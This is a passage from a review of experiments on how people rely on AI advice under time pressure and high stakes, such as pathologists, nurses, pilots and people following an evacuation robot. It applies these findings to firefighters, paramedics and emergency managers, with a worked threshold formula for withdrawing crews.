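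The experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would move to about 40% without the countdown and 42% with it.

The formula differs from the usual weight of advice because it ignores the direction of a change:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

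Suppose an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40%, and two weeks later the expert ignores the AI and says 15%. The usual weight would be −0.25, but this formula gives 5 / (25 + 5), or about 0.17. It therefore counts any change in an expert's estimate as reliance, and rushed people's estimates may vary more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 28 people's answers with a regression, which does not have this problem, and again found that the AI had more influence under the countdown. The experts' own first estimates still had slightly more influence than the AI. Because the data were the same, this is a check on the calculation and not a replication.

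*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of wrong advice by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The average estimate in these cases was 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without, so hurried experts may have made larger mistakes, though 19 cases in each group is weak evidence.

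The AI's advice moved experts from the wrong side of the decision threshold to the right side in 29 judgements, and from the right side to the wrong side in 38. Yet their estimates became more accurate, with an average error of about 12 points compared with 14 or 15 when they worked alone. Advice can therefore improve estimates on average and still lead to worse decisions around a threshold. A temperature forecast could have this effect on a commander who withdraws crews at a fixed limit.

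A first judgement gives less protection when the AI makes the same mistake. When an expert's first estimate was wrong and the AI's was close to it and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer more than the expert's own. When the two estimates were far apart, the expert's own had slightly more influence. This comparison is rough, because a regression has trouble separating the effects of two nearly identical estimates. Experts also rated their confidence higher when the AI agreed with them, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.2. The same problem could arise at a fire if a commander and a program both work from a mistaken report that a building is empty.

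Earlier research on time pressure has mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied on it less. In the team's own data, more experienced experts and those who had been more confident when working alone relied less on the AI.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Wrong advice can do great damage even without time pressure. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives the scale as 0 to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients heading for an emergency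 and low for the rest.

Every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of it:

- no AI;
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

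A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well people separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% loss reduces it to zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% loss makes it −0.6, meaning that the nurses worry more about the patients who are not emergencies.

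Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than predictions. The annotations sometimes contradicted a bad prediction, so this result suggests that showing people the evidence may not be enough to help them catch the error. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo believes overwhelmed everything else on the screen. The annotations might have had more influence if the prediction had been less prominent.

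Participants followed the algorithm's misleading predictions and made mistakes, even on cases that nurses found easy without it. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants interpreted the patient's data, much as the mark on the staircase might change how a commander reads the smoke. They do not think participants were lazy or had deliberately handed over the decision.

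The tool could still do more good than harm overall if enough of its predictions were good. Suppose every prediction is either very good, improving performance by 60%, or very bad, reducing it by 110%. The gains and losses would balance if about 65% of predictions were good. If 90% were good, average performance would be 43% better than without AI. The researchers object to such averages because they can hide rare but disastrous failures.

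The experiment's size makes its main result more convincing than most in this field. But nearly all the participants were still students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people. The researchers' accounts mention no time limit, so the result can be explained without time pressure. It is unknown whether time pressure would have made it worse.

### Pilots who had time to think

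Professionals can also follow incomplete advice when they are in no hurry. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and had them choose an airport in each of three incidents. Eight pilots had a table of airports with no AI, and eight had the same table with recommendations. Another eight had a version that highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended nothing. The last eight had these highlights during normal flight and recommendations once something went wrong.

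In the third incident, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which was nearby and had good transport links to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would be diverting too, and Hanover was filling up. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only the data in the table, which did not include traffic.

Without AI, one of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of eight with recommendations, four with highlights alone and three with highlights followed by recommendations. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain because each group had only eight pilots. The best estimate is that recommendations made this choice six times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from no increase to nearly 40 times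 as likely.

The count also makes the recommendations' effect on pilots' thinking look larger than it was. Two of the pilots without AI overlooked traffic and avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer. So about three of the eight pilots without AI overlooked traffic, compared with six of those who had recommendations. The advice may have done harm partly by steering pilots away from Berlin, where the traffic problem they had missed would not have affected them. The highlights may have had a similar effect, because they marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway fine.

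The pilots had no time pressure in this incident. They did in the second, when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, but overreliance could not be detected there. The system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including all but one of those without AI.

Advice given before an emergency can help people form their own judgement, which they can then compare with later advice. In the heart attack case, pilots who had the highlights during normal flight had often already worked out where they would go in an emergency. When the recommendation appeared, they used it to confirm their plan. Pilots who saw only a recommendation had to check it first. They took 82 seconds longer on average than those who had both the highlights and a recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance.

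### Following a robot that had failed

The best-known experiment on misplaced reliance in an emergency is from 2016, when Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of the 26 volunteers in the main experiment, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. While each volunteer was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards a back exit, away from the marked door the volunteer had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen its mistake a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, some people obeyed even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

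The volunteers' behavior in the main experiment was less irrational than it sounds. The robot pointed away from the smoke, and people in a university building might reasonably have assumed that someone had programmed it with the exits. They may also have guessed that the emergency was part of the study. These explanations fit the follow-up less well, but it involved only a handful of people.

Attempts to find the same effect in other settings have had mixed results. When the same research group used a virtual maze, participants' trust in a robot fell by about half after it guided them badly, and those who trusted it less were less likely to use it again. A virtual maze has no smoke, and people in it have time to remember the robot's mistake. No published study appears to have repeated the smoke experiment with firefighters or other responders.

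One of the ambulance clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues expected crews to do the opposite of Robinette's volunteers. If a device lost its connection in the field, the clinician said, "no one's ever going to take it out again". Both reactions are plausible, because a visitor in an unfamiliar building has little to go on except the robot, whereas an ambulance crew can put the device away and follow protocol.

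### How far the results apply to emergency crews

Expertise is the most obvious difference between responders and most of the people in these experiments. The alien puzzles were new to everyone, and Robinette's volunteers were not trained in evacuation. A firefighter who has searched many smoky buildings can also draw on that experience, and the pathologists' results suggest that experience reduces reliance. But the pilots were experienced too, and most of those given recommendations overlooked the traffic. Rescue crews can face much the same problem if software sends every ambulance from a large accident to the nearest hospital. Each recommendation may look right to the crew that receives it while the hospital runs out of beds.

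Responders may also find advice harder to check than the nurses did. The nurses had the patient's data in front of them and still followed misleading predictions. An incident commander outside a building often can't see the room that a forecast describes, and so has less evidence for spotting a bad forecast. The crew inside can feel the heat and may be better able to spot one, but this helps only if someone asks them.

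The experiments did a poor job of imitating the time pressure of an emergency. The pathologists knew that they had ten seconds, and could still answer after the time ran out. At a fire, nobody knows how long a floor will last, and an answer that comes too late is useless. But a commander can sometimes gain time by pulling a crew back, which no participant could do. A countdown on a website is also unlikely to overwhelm anyone, and stress does not always harm performance. Hou and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who feel able to meet a demand may become more focused, while those who feel overwhelmed tend to remember less and organise their work less well.

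Emergency crews can also prepare, as the pilots did, because they have a few minutes on the way to a call. One paramedic told Hou and colleagues that they look up the protocols they expect to need during the drive. Software could help with this while crews still have time to question its advice. However, any errors in the dispatch notes would carry over into a plan made on the way.

Most of the experiments also tested people alone, while responders usually have a partner who could notice a mistake. This protection may weaken in an emergency, when partners have no time for long discussions. One paramedic's advice for when a partner suddenly changes approach was to "get on board with the program and figure it out later". If the partner changed approach because of a wrong recommendation, both would then be acting on it.

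Finally, the experiments placed the advice where participants could hardly miss it, whereas a responder's screen may be in a pocket or under a glove. Suppose that commanders follow 80% of correct warnings in a laboratory but read only 40% of warnings at real fires. If they follow the same share of the correct warnings they read, they will follow only 32% of all correct warnings. They would also miss many wrong warnings, so a laboratory study could overstate overreliance at real fires and greatly understate underreliance.

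## Risk to others and risk to oneself

A wrong order at a fire can kill a trapped resident or the crew searching for them, whereas a wrong answer about a hotel review harms nobody. An incident commander in the street puts other people's lives at risk, while a firefighter on the stairs also risks their own. Such stakes could make people rely on advice either more or less, and the reasons for each are equally plausible. Judging which response would be a mistake requires first working out how stakes should affect the decision.

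### When a warning justifies withdrawing

Suppose two firefighters are searching a room for a trapped resident when an AI gives a probability *p* that the room will collapse. The crew has no time to carry the resident out, so a collapse would kill the resident whatever the commander decides. It would kill the firefighters only if they were still inside.

The commander can make two mistakes. Withdrawing from a room that would have held costs *F* victim lives on average, and staying in a room that collapses costs *L* crew lives. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F from withdrawing and p × L from staying, so the crew should withdraw if

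p > F / (F + L)

If the resident has a 50% chance of surviving with the crew's help and none without it, F is 0.5. If a collapse would kill both firefighters, L is 2. The threshold is then 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%. Assuming the forecast is sound, the crew should stay if the AI gives a 15% chance of collapse and leave if it gives 30%.

| Situation | F | L | Withdraw if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resident, two firefighters | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
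| Ten times as many of each | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Three residents, two firefighters | 1.5 | 2 | 43% |
| One resident who is almost certainly dead | 0.05 | 2 | 2% |
| One resident, a robot instead of a crew | 0.5 | 0.01 | 98% |

Multiplying both losses by ten makes the decision far graver but leaves the threshold at 20%. Sending a robot instead of a crew changes the threshold completely, because leaving the robot inside costs almost nothing. (The 0.01 allows for the harm that losing the robot might do to later rescues.)

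The formula counts all lives equally. A fire service that gave a firefighter's life double weight would set L at 4 and withdraw at 11%. Besides p, the commander needs to know the resident's chance of survival, which software that predicts only the collapse does not estimate. If that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the threshold could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and a 10% risk of collapse might justify an order to stay or to withdraw.

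The stakes should affect the commander's beliefs less than their orders. Suppose the commander puts the risk of collapse at 10% and the AI puts it at 30%. How far the commander should move towards the AI's figure depends on which of them is usually more accurate, and neither F nor L affects that. But a commander who fully accepts the 30% forecast should still keep the crew inside if there are three residents to save. A researcher who recorded only the order would wrongly conclude that the commander had rejected the advice.

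Higher stakes can also justify more checking. At a 30% risk in the original example, the commander's best choice without further information is to withdraw, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 lives. A perfect, instant check would remove this loss, because the crew would leave only if the room was going to collapse. The check would therefore save an average of 0.35 lives, or 3.5 lives if both losses were ten times as large.

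Real checks take time, and the delay can kill. Suppose the crew waits outside during the check, and the wait reduces the resident's chance of survival from 50% to 30%. The delay then loses an expected 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 lives, which reduces the check's net benefit to 0.21 lives. If the wait eliminates the resident's chance of survival, the check has no net benefit. Having more people at risk increases the check's benefit and the delay's harm in the same proportion, so it doesn't make a slow check more worthwhile. It does justify more effort on checks that require only money or attention.

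### Reasons to rely more or less

A commander might follow advice partly to share the blame if someone dies. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), AI may be worse than a colleague for this purpose. In four online studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. The team was either a person and an AI or two people, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the person being judged, either the participant or another employee.

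| The team's mistake | Person judged | Responsibility when working with AI | Responsibility when working with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first study) | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial details | Another employee | 66 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (fourth study) | Another employee | 64 | 55 |
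| Discrimination (fourth study) | Oneself | 56 | 45 |

People held the human more responsible for a mistake when the other team member was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. This seems to be partly because they thought the AI had less freedom to act, a belief that accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second study. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference, but the mistakes involved falsified loan documents, which are far less serious than a death.

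These results suggest that a commander who hopes to share the blame would prefer a colleague's advice to a program's. They don't show that the commander would reject the program. In the first study, participants still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, so an AI may protect the commander from some of the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues measured blame after a mistake, and nobody in their studies was given advice to accept or refuse.

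Self-doubt could also make people rely more on AI. A firefighter who trusts their own sense of whether a floor will hold when they are alone on it may hesitate to risk a colleague's life on it. Wanting the best information, they might consult an AI forecast they would otherwise ignore. This would be sensible if the forecast were accurate, but the firefighter's doubt is not evidence that it is.

A sense of duty could reduce reliance on AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people are reluctant to let machines make moral decisions that affect third parties. But people who refuse to hand over a decision may still want advice on it. For example, a commander who would never let software order a withdrawal might still welcome its forecast. The paper's own study likewise treats consulting an AI, letting it draft a message and letting it act as separate roles.

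The need to justify a decision can lead a commander to reject a warning or to follow it. A commander may reject an unexplained warning because "the computer said so" would sound weak at an inquiry. But if the software records the warning, rejecting it and losing a firefighter might be even harder to defend. Some of the trauma care providers shared this worry.

Anticipated regret, the expectation of wishing one had chosen differently, could make people cautious about overriding AI or about obeying it. Kumano, Hamilton and Bahrami (2021), in *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others*, found that it influenced people less when they chose for someone else than when they chose for themselves, in gambles for small amounts of money. They recruited 50 pairs of people who knew each other and had one member of each pair choose between two gambles, sometimes for themselves and sometimes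 for their partner. After every choice, the player saw how both gambles had turned out.

The researchers calculated the regret each gamble could cause as the gap between its worst result and the other gamble's best result. Suppose one gamble wins or loses 50 points, and the other wins 200 points or loses 50. Choosing the first could lead to a regret of 250 points. Choosing the second could lead to a regret of only 100, so a player who wanted to avoid regret would lean towards it.

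When choosing for their partner, players gave less weight to possible regret and were more drawn to risky gambles than when choosing for themselves. They became more cautious about both when the partner was watching. The bonuses averaged £1.57, so this is weak evidence about decisions that could kill someone. The players also always learned how the other choice would have turned out, but a commander who withdraws a crew may never find out whether two more minutes of searching would have saved the resident.

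### Investing one's own money or someone else's

In 2023, a master's student ran the most direct test of stakes to oneself and to others, an online experiment with 384 UK adults. Each participant read about an investment and decided what percentage of their own or another person's savings to put into it. The high-stakes version offered a larger possible gain and a greater risk of loss. Participants then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human financial adviser, and gave a final answer.

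The advice was always six to nine percentage points above or below the participant's first answer. Someone who wanted to invest 30%, for example, might see a recommendation of 37%. The table gives the average weight of advice in each group.

| Decision | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, own savings | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Low stakes, another person's savings | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| High stakes, own savings | 0.45 | 0.51 |
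| High stakes, another person's savings | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Participants gave AI advice less weight than human advice overall (0.45 compared with 0.61). Neither the size of the stakes nor whose money it was clearly changed how much they relied on the AI. When the stakes were high, they gave human advice significantly more weight when deciding for another person than for themselves. This would be expected if people wanted to share the blame and felt that only a human could take some of it. However, this was one of many comparisons, and the difference appeared only among people advised to invest more, so the finding needs to be replicated.

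Deciding for someone else may still affect how much weight people give AI advice, even though no effect was found. Averaged over both levels of stakes, the weight was about 0.04 higher for another person's savings than for one's own. With around 94 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.07 to a rise of about 0.15. If a commander expected flashover in 10 minutes and the AI forecast 4, a rise of 0.15 would move the commander's estimate almost a minute closer to the forecast, which could matter at a fire.

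Before seeing any advice, participants invested an average of 42% in the low-stakes version and 25% in the high-stakes one. They also invested 39% of another person's savings but only 28% of their own. The stakes therefore affected how much people invested but did not clearly affect how much the AI influenced them. This fits the distinction between the threshold for action and the weight a forecast deserves.

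But the money was imaginary. There was also no correct answer, so the experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether they should have. And the advice was always close to the participant's own opinion. A difference of seven percentage points is like a slight disagreement between two officers about a fire, whereas a warning to abandon a search contradicts the commander's whole plan.

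People gave more weight to advice to invest less (median 0.71) than to advice to invest more (median 0.50). They may have found it easier to accept advice that seemed cautious. In a rescue, it's often unclear which choice is cautious, because leaving protects the crew and staying protects the victim. A commander who thinks mainly of the crew might be too quick to accept a false warning, and one who thinks mainly of the victim might be too quick to accept a false assurance that the room is safe.

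The results also differ from those of an earlier study by Utz and colleagues (2021) on moral decisions. Their participants were less favourable towards using an algorithm when a decision affected themselves than when they decided for others, but only in the highest-stakes scenario. However, that study measured attitudes, and people may dislike the idea of an algorithm deciding about them but still follow its advice.

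### Advising someone else

People might rely too little on outside information because they want to make their own decisions. If so, they would be more willing to recommend it to somebody else than to follow it themselves. Yonah and Kessler (2021), in *They don't Know Better than I do*, tested this with information from a crowd, not from an AI. Participants watched 150 moving dots and had to say whether the 5% that moved together were going left or right. The rest moved at random.

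After ten practice rounds, each participant in the first experiment could either watch one more set of dots or see the answers of 20 other people. A correct answer earned them $2. One person watching the dots would be right about 67% of the time, and the majority of 20 people about 91%. Even so, 70 of the 106 participants (66%) chose to watch the dots. One said of being right or wrong, "I want it to be because I chose the outcome".

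That reason should not apply when somebody else has to answer. In another experiment, 102 participants did the same practice rounds and then advised a fictional person which source to use. Seventy-two (71%) recommended watching the dots. The small difference from the first experiment could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 17.

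The second experiment also removed the $2 bonus, so it changed both who would benefit and whether any money was involved. These changes could have had opposite effects and cancelled each other out. Nobody was harmed if Sarah got the answer wrong, either. The experiment still suggests that the desire to choose for oneself was not the main reason people ignored the crowd. They may have overestimated how well a person could judge the dots. In both experiments, those who preferred the dots had been more confident during practice but no more accurate.

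### Random advice about whom to kill

People in a more serious simulation readily gave up their own judgements. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 558 people in two experiments decided whether to fire missiles at simulated targets. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could cause the suffering and death of children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

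A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant at random. It had said earlier that it could make mistakes and had stressed that the final decision was the participant's. The participant then made a second judgement and decided whether to fire. Participants did not learn during the task whether any judgement was right.

The 135 participants in the first experiment were correct in 72% of their first judgements. When the robot disagreed, they changed their judgement 58% of the time, and accuracy fell to 54%. They also went against their first judgement in 62% of their decisions about whether to fire. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no significant difference. Participants in the second experiment saw different virtual robots and also reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed.

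The totals from the first experiment allow a rough estimate of both kinds of reliance. With only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed was right whenever the participant was wrong. If participants' first judgements were as accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed as in the other rounds, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. That puts their relative self-reliance at about 47% and their relative AI reliance at about 72%. The dermatologists described earlier were far harder to persuade, scoring 86% and 10% respectively.

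Self-doubt probably explains much of the difference. Participants had only a brief glimpse to remember, and they rated their confidence in their first judgements at an average of 55 out of 100. When the robot disagreed, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Changing their answer did not make them more confident. Following the robot was not obviously foolish for participants who felt they were guessing, because nobody had told them that its advice was random, but their own guesses were better than they realised.

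Holbrook and colleagues had no low-stakes comparison group, so their experiments can't show that the threat of killing civilians made people rely on the robot more. The same people might have changed just as many answers if the pictures had shown cats and dogs. One sign that participants did consider the harm is that those who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. They may have considered a wrongful killing worse than a missed enemy, and so wanted stronger evidence before firing.

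A commander might show a similar pattern if software contradicted their judgment about whether a building was empty. The commander could easily order another search after a warning that somebody was inside, but might not stop a search after an assurance that everyone was out. This would be reasonable when searching is safe, but dangerous if the commander gave little thought to the crew's safety.

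*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants' choices had consequences for themselves and for other people. Just knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to rely on it too much, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often led to poor results for the participants and undesirable ones for third parties. Possible harm to others therefore did not prevent overreliance. The finding doesn't show whether it reduced overreliance, since that would require comparing the same decision with and without a third party.

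### Less trust for sicker patients

Clinicians report less trust in AI for sicker patients. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at a health system in Atlanta about how far they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. The respondents, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments, included doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

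| Kind of patient | Clinicians who would trust AI somewhat or strongly |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a general ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a general ward | 47% |
| In the emergency department, with an unclear condition | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

Strong distrust of AI rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill. The clinicians may have been reacting to uncertainty as much as to danger. A critically ill patient's condition can change within minutes, and an AI may have been trained on few similar cases. Trust was also just as low for emergency patients whose condition was unclear, some of whom would turn out to have nothing serious.

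Lower trust would be justified if the AI were less accurate for critically ill patients. It would be a serious mistake if the AI were still more accurate than the clinicians, because rejecting a warning does the most harm when the patient is close to death. The survey didn't measure the accuracy of the AI or the clinicians. Its questions were about imagined recommendations, and only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice.

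People can also reject a better algorithm even when nothing suggests that it performs worse in serious cases. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz and colleagues (2023) had participants choose between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time, in scenarios ranging from choosing a recipe to diagnosing a disease. Participants earned money when their choice succeeded, so the algorithm was always the better option. But they chose it less often as the scenarios seemed more serious.

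Driving and diagnosis differ from recipes in more than their seriousness. The participants were also choosing who would do the whole task, so they might have accepted advice from the same algorithm if they could have made the final decision themselves. The experiment is still a warning for emergency services because it suggests that people may refuse a more accurate system when its extra accuracy would save the most lives.

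### One experiment, two conclusions

Researchers often raise the stakes with money, because they can pay people for right answers without endangering anyone. The hotel-review study by Haduong and Smith shows how much the result can depend on the way researchers do this. Its first version, *Raising the Stakes* (October 2024), concluded that people used AI advice more appropriately when more money was at stake. A later version rejected the idea that performance pressure improves appropriate reliance.

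The first version tested whether having any stakes helps, because participants in its low-stakes condition received a flat payment whether their answers were right or wrong. The later version tested whether raising the stakes helps further. Participants in its low-stakes condition already earned a $0.50 bonus for each right answer, and the high-stakes condition added a $0.80 penalty for each wrong one, which increased the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30.

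Both results could be correct. Someone paid a flat fee has little reason to read a review carefully, so even a small penalty may improve their work. Someone who already earns a bonus may be trying as hard as they can. If so, the later result is the better guide to emergency work, where responders already have strong reasons to get the answer right.

The first result also has weaker support. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and rejected about three quarters of the submissions. This left a small and unusual sample, and the effects were tiny. The later version used 302 people from Prolific, another recruitment site, and tested each of them under every kind of pressure.

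People in the later version took the penalty seriously. They spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but were hardly any more accurate. People can detect fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing, so the extra time gave them almost no useful information. Similarly, a commander who looks at a ceiling for longer will learn more only if it shows signs of weakness that the commander can recognise.

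The later paper is also inconsistent about how much the penalty mattered, describing an "observable negative effect" on appropriate reliance in the results but only minor effects in the conclusion. When the AI didn't explain its verdict, people under the penalty resisted wrong advice somewhat less often and used right advice about as often as without the penalty. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, they used right advice slightly more often. These small, mixed changes don't support a general rule that higher stakes improve or worsen reliance.

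Money had a clearer effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In one study, people who could choose whether to ask for AI advice asked much less often when they could gain or lose money. In another, 853 people could not choose whether they received advice. Higher stakes made their answers more accurate only when they received it, perhaps because they examined it more carefully.

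The same studies found that AI advice made people much less willing to say that they did not know the answer. Putting money at stake made them only slightly more willing to admit this. This could matter in an emergency, because recognizing "I don't know" often prompts a commander to send someone to look. If a forecast makes the commander feel less uncertain, they may skip a check that the stakes would justify.

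### Danger to the person deciding

These studies of money leave out fear for one's own safety. *The effect of risk on trust attitude and trust behavior in interaction with information and decision automation* (Hoesterey and Onnasch, 2023) came closer to it by using virtual reality. Participants made a diagnosis from several readings while standing at a low or great virtual height, and a mistake could make them fall. Some had automation that only organised the information, and others had automation that also suggested the diagnosis.

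Height did not affect how much participants said they trusted the automation, but it did affect how they used it. Those who received a suggested diagnosis checked the readings less than those who received only organised information, and checked less and less as the automation kept proving reliable. This drop was much smaller at a great height, which makes sense because checking is more valuable when the danger is greater.

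A virtual fall is frightening, but participants knew it could not hurt them. Checking the readings also put nobody else at risk, whereas a firefighter who checks a doubtful floor may use up air or time needed to reach a victim. The experiment supports the idea that danger to oneself encourages checking, but it did not test whether people still check when doing so endangers someone else.

People do not always stay alert when they are in danger themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on when drivers take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the automated system, the less likely they were to stay aware of their surroundings. Drivers have a personal interest in avoiding a crash, but hours of uneventful driving may make the danger seem remote. The research compared more and less trusting drivers, so it doesn't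 show how the same drivers would behave if the danger increased.

Robinette's volunteers also followed a robot when their own safety seemed to be at stake. Fear can motivate people to check a robot's guidance, but only if they have other information to check it against, and the volunteers had little.

Risk to oneself might also make responders rely on some kinds of advice more than others. A firefighter who wants to leave a dangerous room has a motive to accept a collapse warning and to question an assurance that the room is safe. A strong sense of duty could have the opposite effect, because a firefighter who has just heard a child cry may refuse to believe the warning. Both firefighters would be judging the advice by whether it supports what they already want to do, and measuring only their average reliance would miss this.

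### Testing responders and their managers

No published study appears to combine field observations of responders and their managers with an experiment that varies who would suffer from a mistake. The Swiss drone trial by Li and colleagues included both firefighters and commanders. Taking part was compulsory and unpaid, so the participants were not only enthusiasts, as they might be in a volunteer study. But the researchers did not vary the danger to the crew or the victims.

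An experiment could use the threshold formula. Firefighters and commanders would enter a virtual fire, estimate the risk of collapse, see the AI's forecast and estimate the risk again. They would then decide whether to withdraw, and could spend some of the victim's remaining time on a check. In one version the participant would be inside the building, and in another they would send a colleague. If the number of people at risk stayed the same, a participant who valued all lives equally would withdraw at the same probability of collapse in both versions.

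Recording a commander's risk estimates before and after seeing the AI's forecast, as well as the order given, would help distinguish reliance on the AI from the level of risk the commander accepts. Suppose a commander always moves halfway towards the AI's forecast, but withdraws at a 10% risk when they are inside themselves and at 20% when a colleague is. This commander relies on the AI equally in both cases but is less willing to risk their own life than a colleague's. Another commander might withdraw at 20% in both cases but ignore the AI whenever a colleague is in danger. Training in how to use forecasts might help the second commander, but the first would need a clearer rule about acceptable risk.

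Finding enough responders would be difficult. If half of participants withdrew in one version and 60% in the other, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person made one decision. The Austrian breathing-apparatus experiment described earlier had 63 commanders. Having each participant make many decisions would reduce the number needed, but after seeing a dozen virtual colleagues die, participants may stop treating them as colleagues.

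## How supervising managers affect reliance

A firefighter rarely decides alone how to respond to a collapse warning. The fire chief may have bought the software that produced it, the incident commander may have chosen to pass it on, and a written rule may require the crew to leave. Someone may later read the log to see who obeyed. Managers can therefore affect reliance by choosing the tool, deciding who sees its output, ordering or forbidding its use, monitoring who follows it and assigning blame when something goes wrong. The best experiments on these powers come from other workplaces, while most of the evidence from the emergency services is from interviews and surveys.

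### Managers at the scene and in the office

Crew leaders and incident commanders direct people they can see or reach by radio. They can question advice, ask the crew what the room looks like and change an order within seconds. Emergency managers are officials who plan for disasters and coordinate fire services, police, hospitals, schools and charities, usually without commanding a crew. They may call for an evacuation hours before a flood arrives, so they have more time to check a forecast. But if they follow a wrong one, they can misdirect several agencies at once.

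*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Many of these agencies could not, therefore, follow a rule that a second person must check everything the AI produces.

Greenberg and Anderson drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, held between December 2025 and March 2026. Participants most often complained that they struggled to keep track of what was happening in a disaster. A rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". Participants most wanted AI to predict a disaster's effects and condense information. They also feared that misjudging an important sign would lead them to act wrongly or not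 at all.

*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that emergency managers in earlier workshops wanted AI to supplement human judgement, not replace it. They worried about overreliance and about systems that don't show how they reach a result. Virginia Tech's *Can AI tools help in an emergency?* (2024) describes surveys of emergency managers on whether and why they would use AI for managerial tasks. The workshops and surveys recorded managers' opinions rather than their decisions.

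### Choosing the tool

The choice of tool limits how well anyone can rely on it. If a chief buys a program that almost never warns of flashover in closed bedrooms, as NIST's P-Flash almost never did in test burns, the crew's good judgement won't produce the missing warnings. The chief may not know about the weakness. Jensen and colleagues found that emergency managers choose from a crowded market with limited time and technical capacity, and with little standardised information about how products perform in practice.

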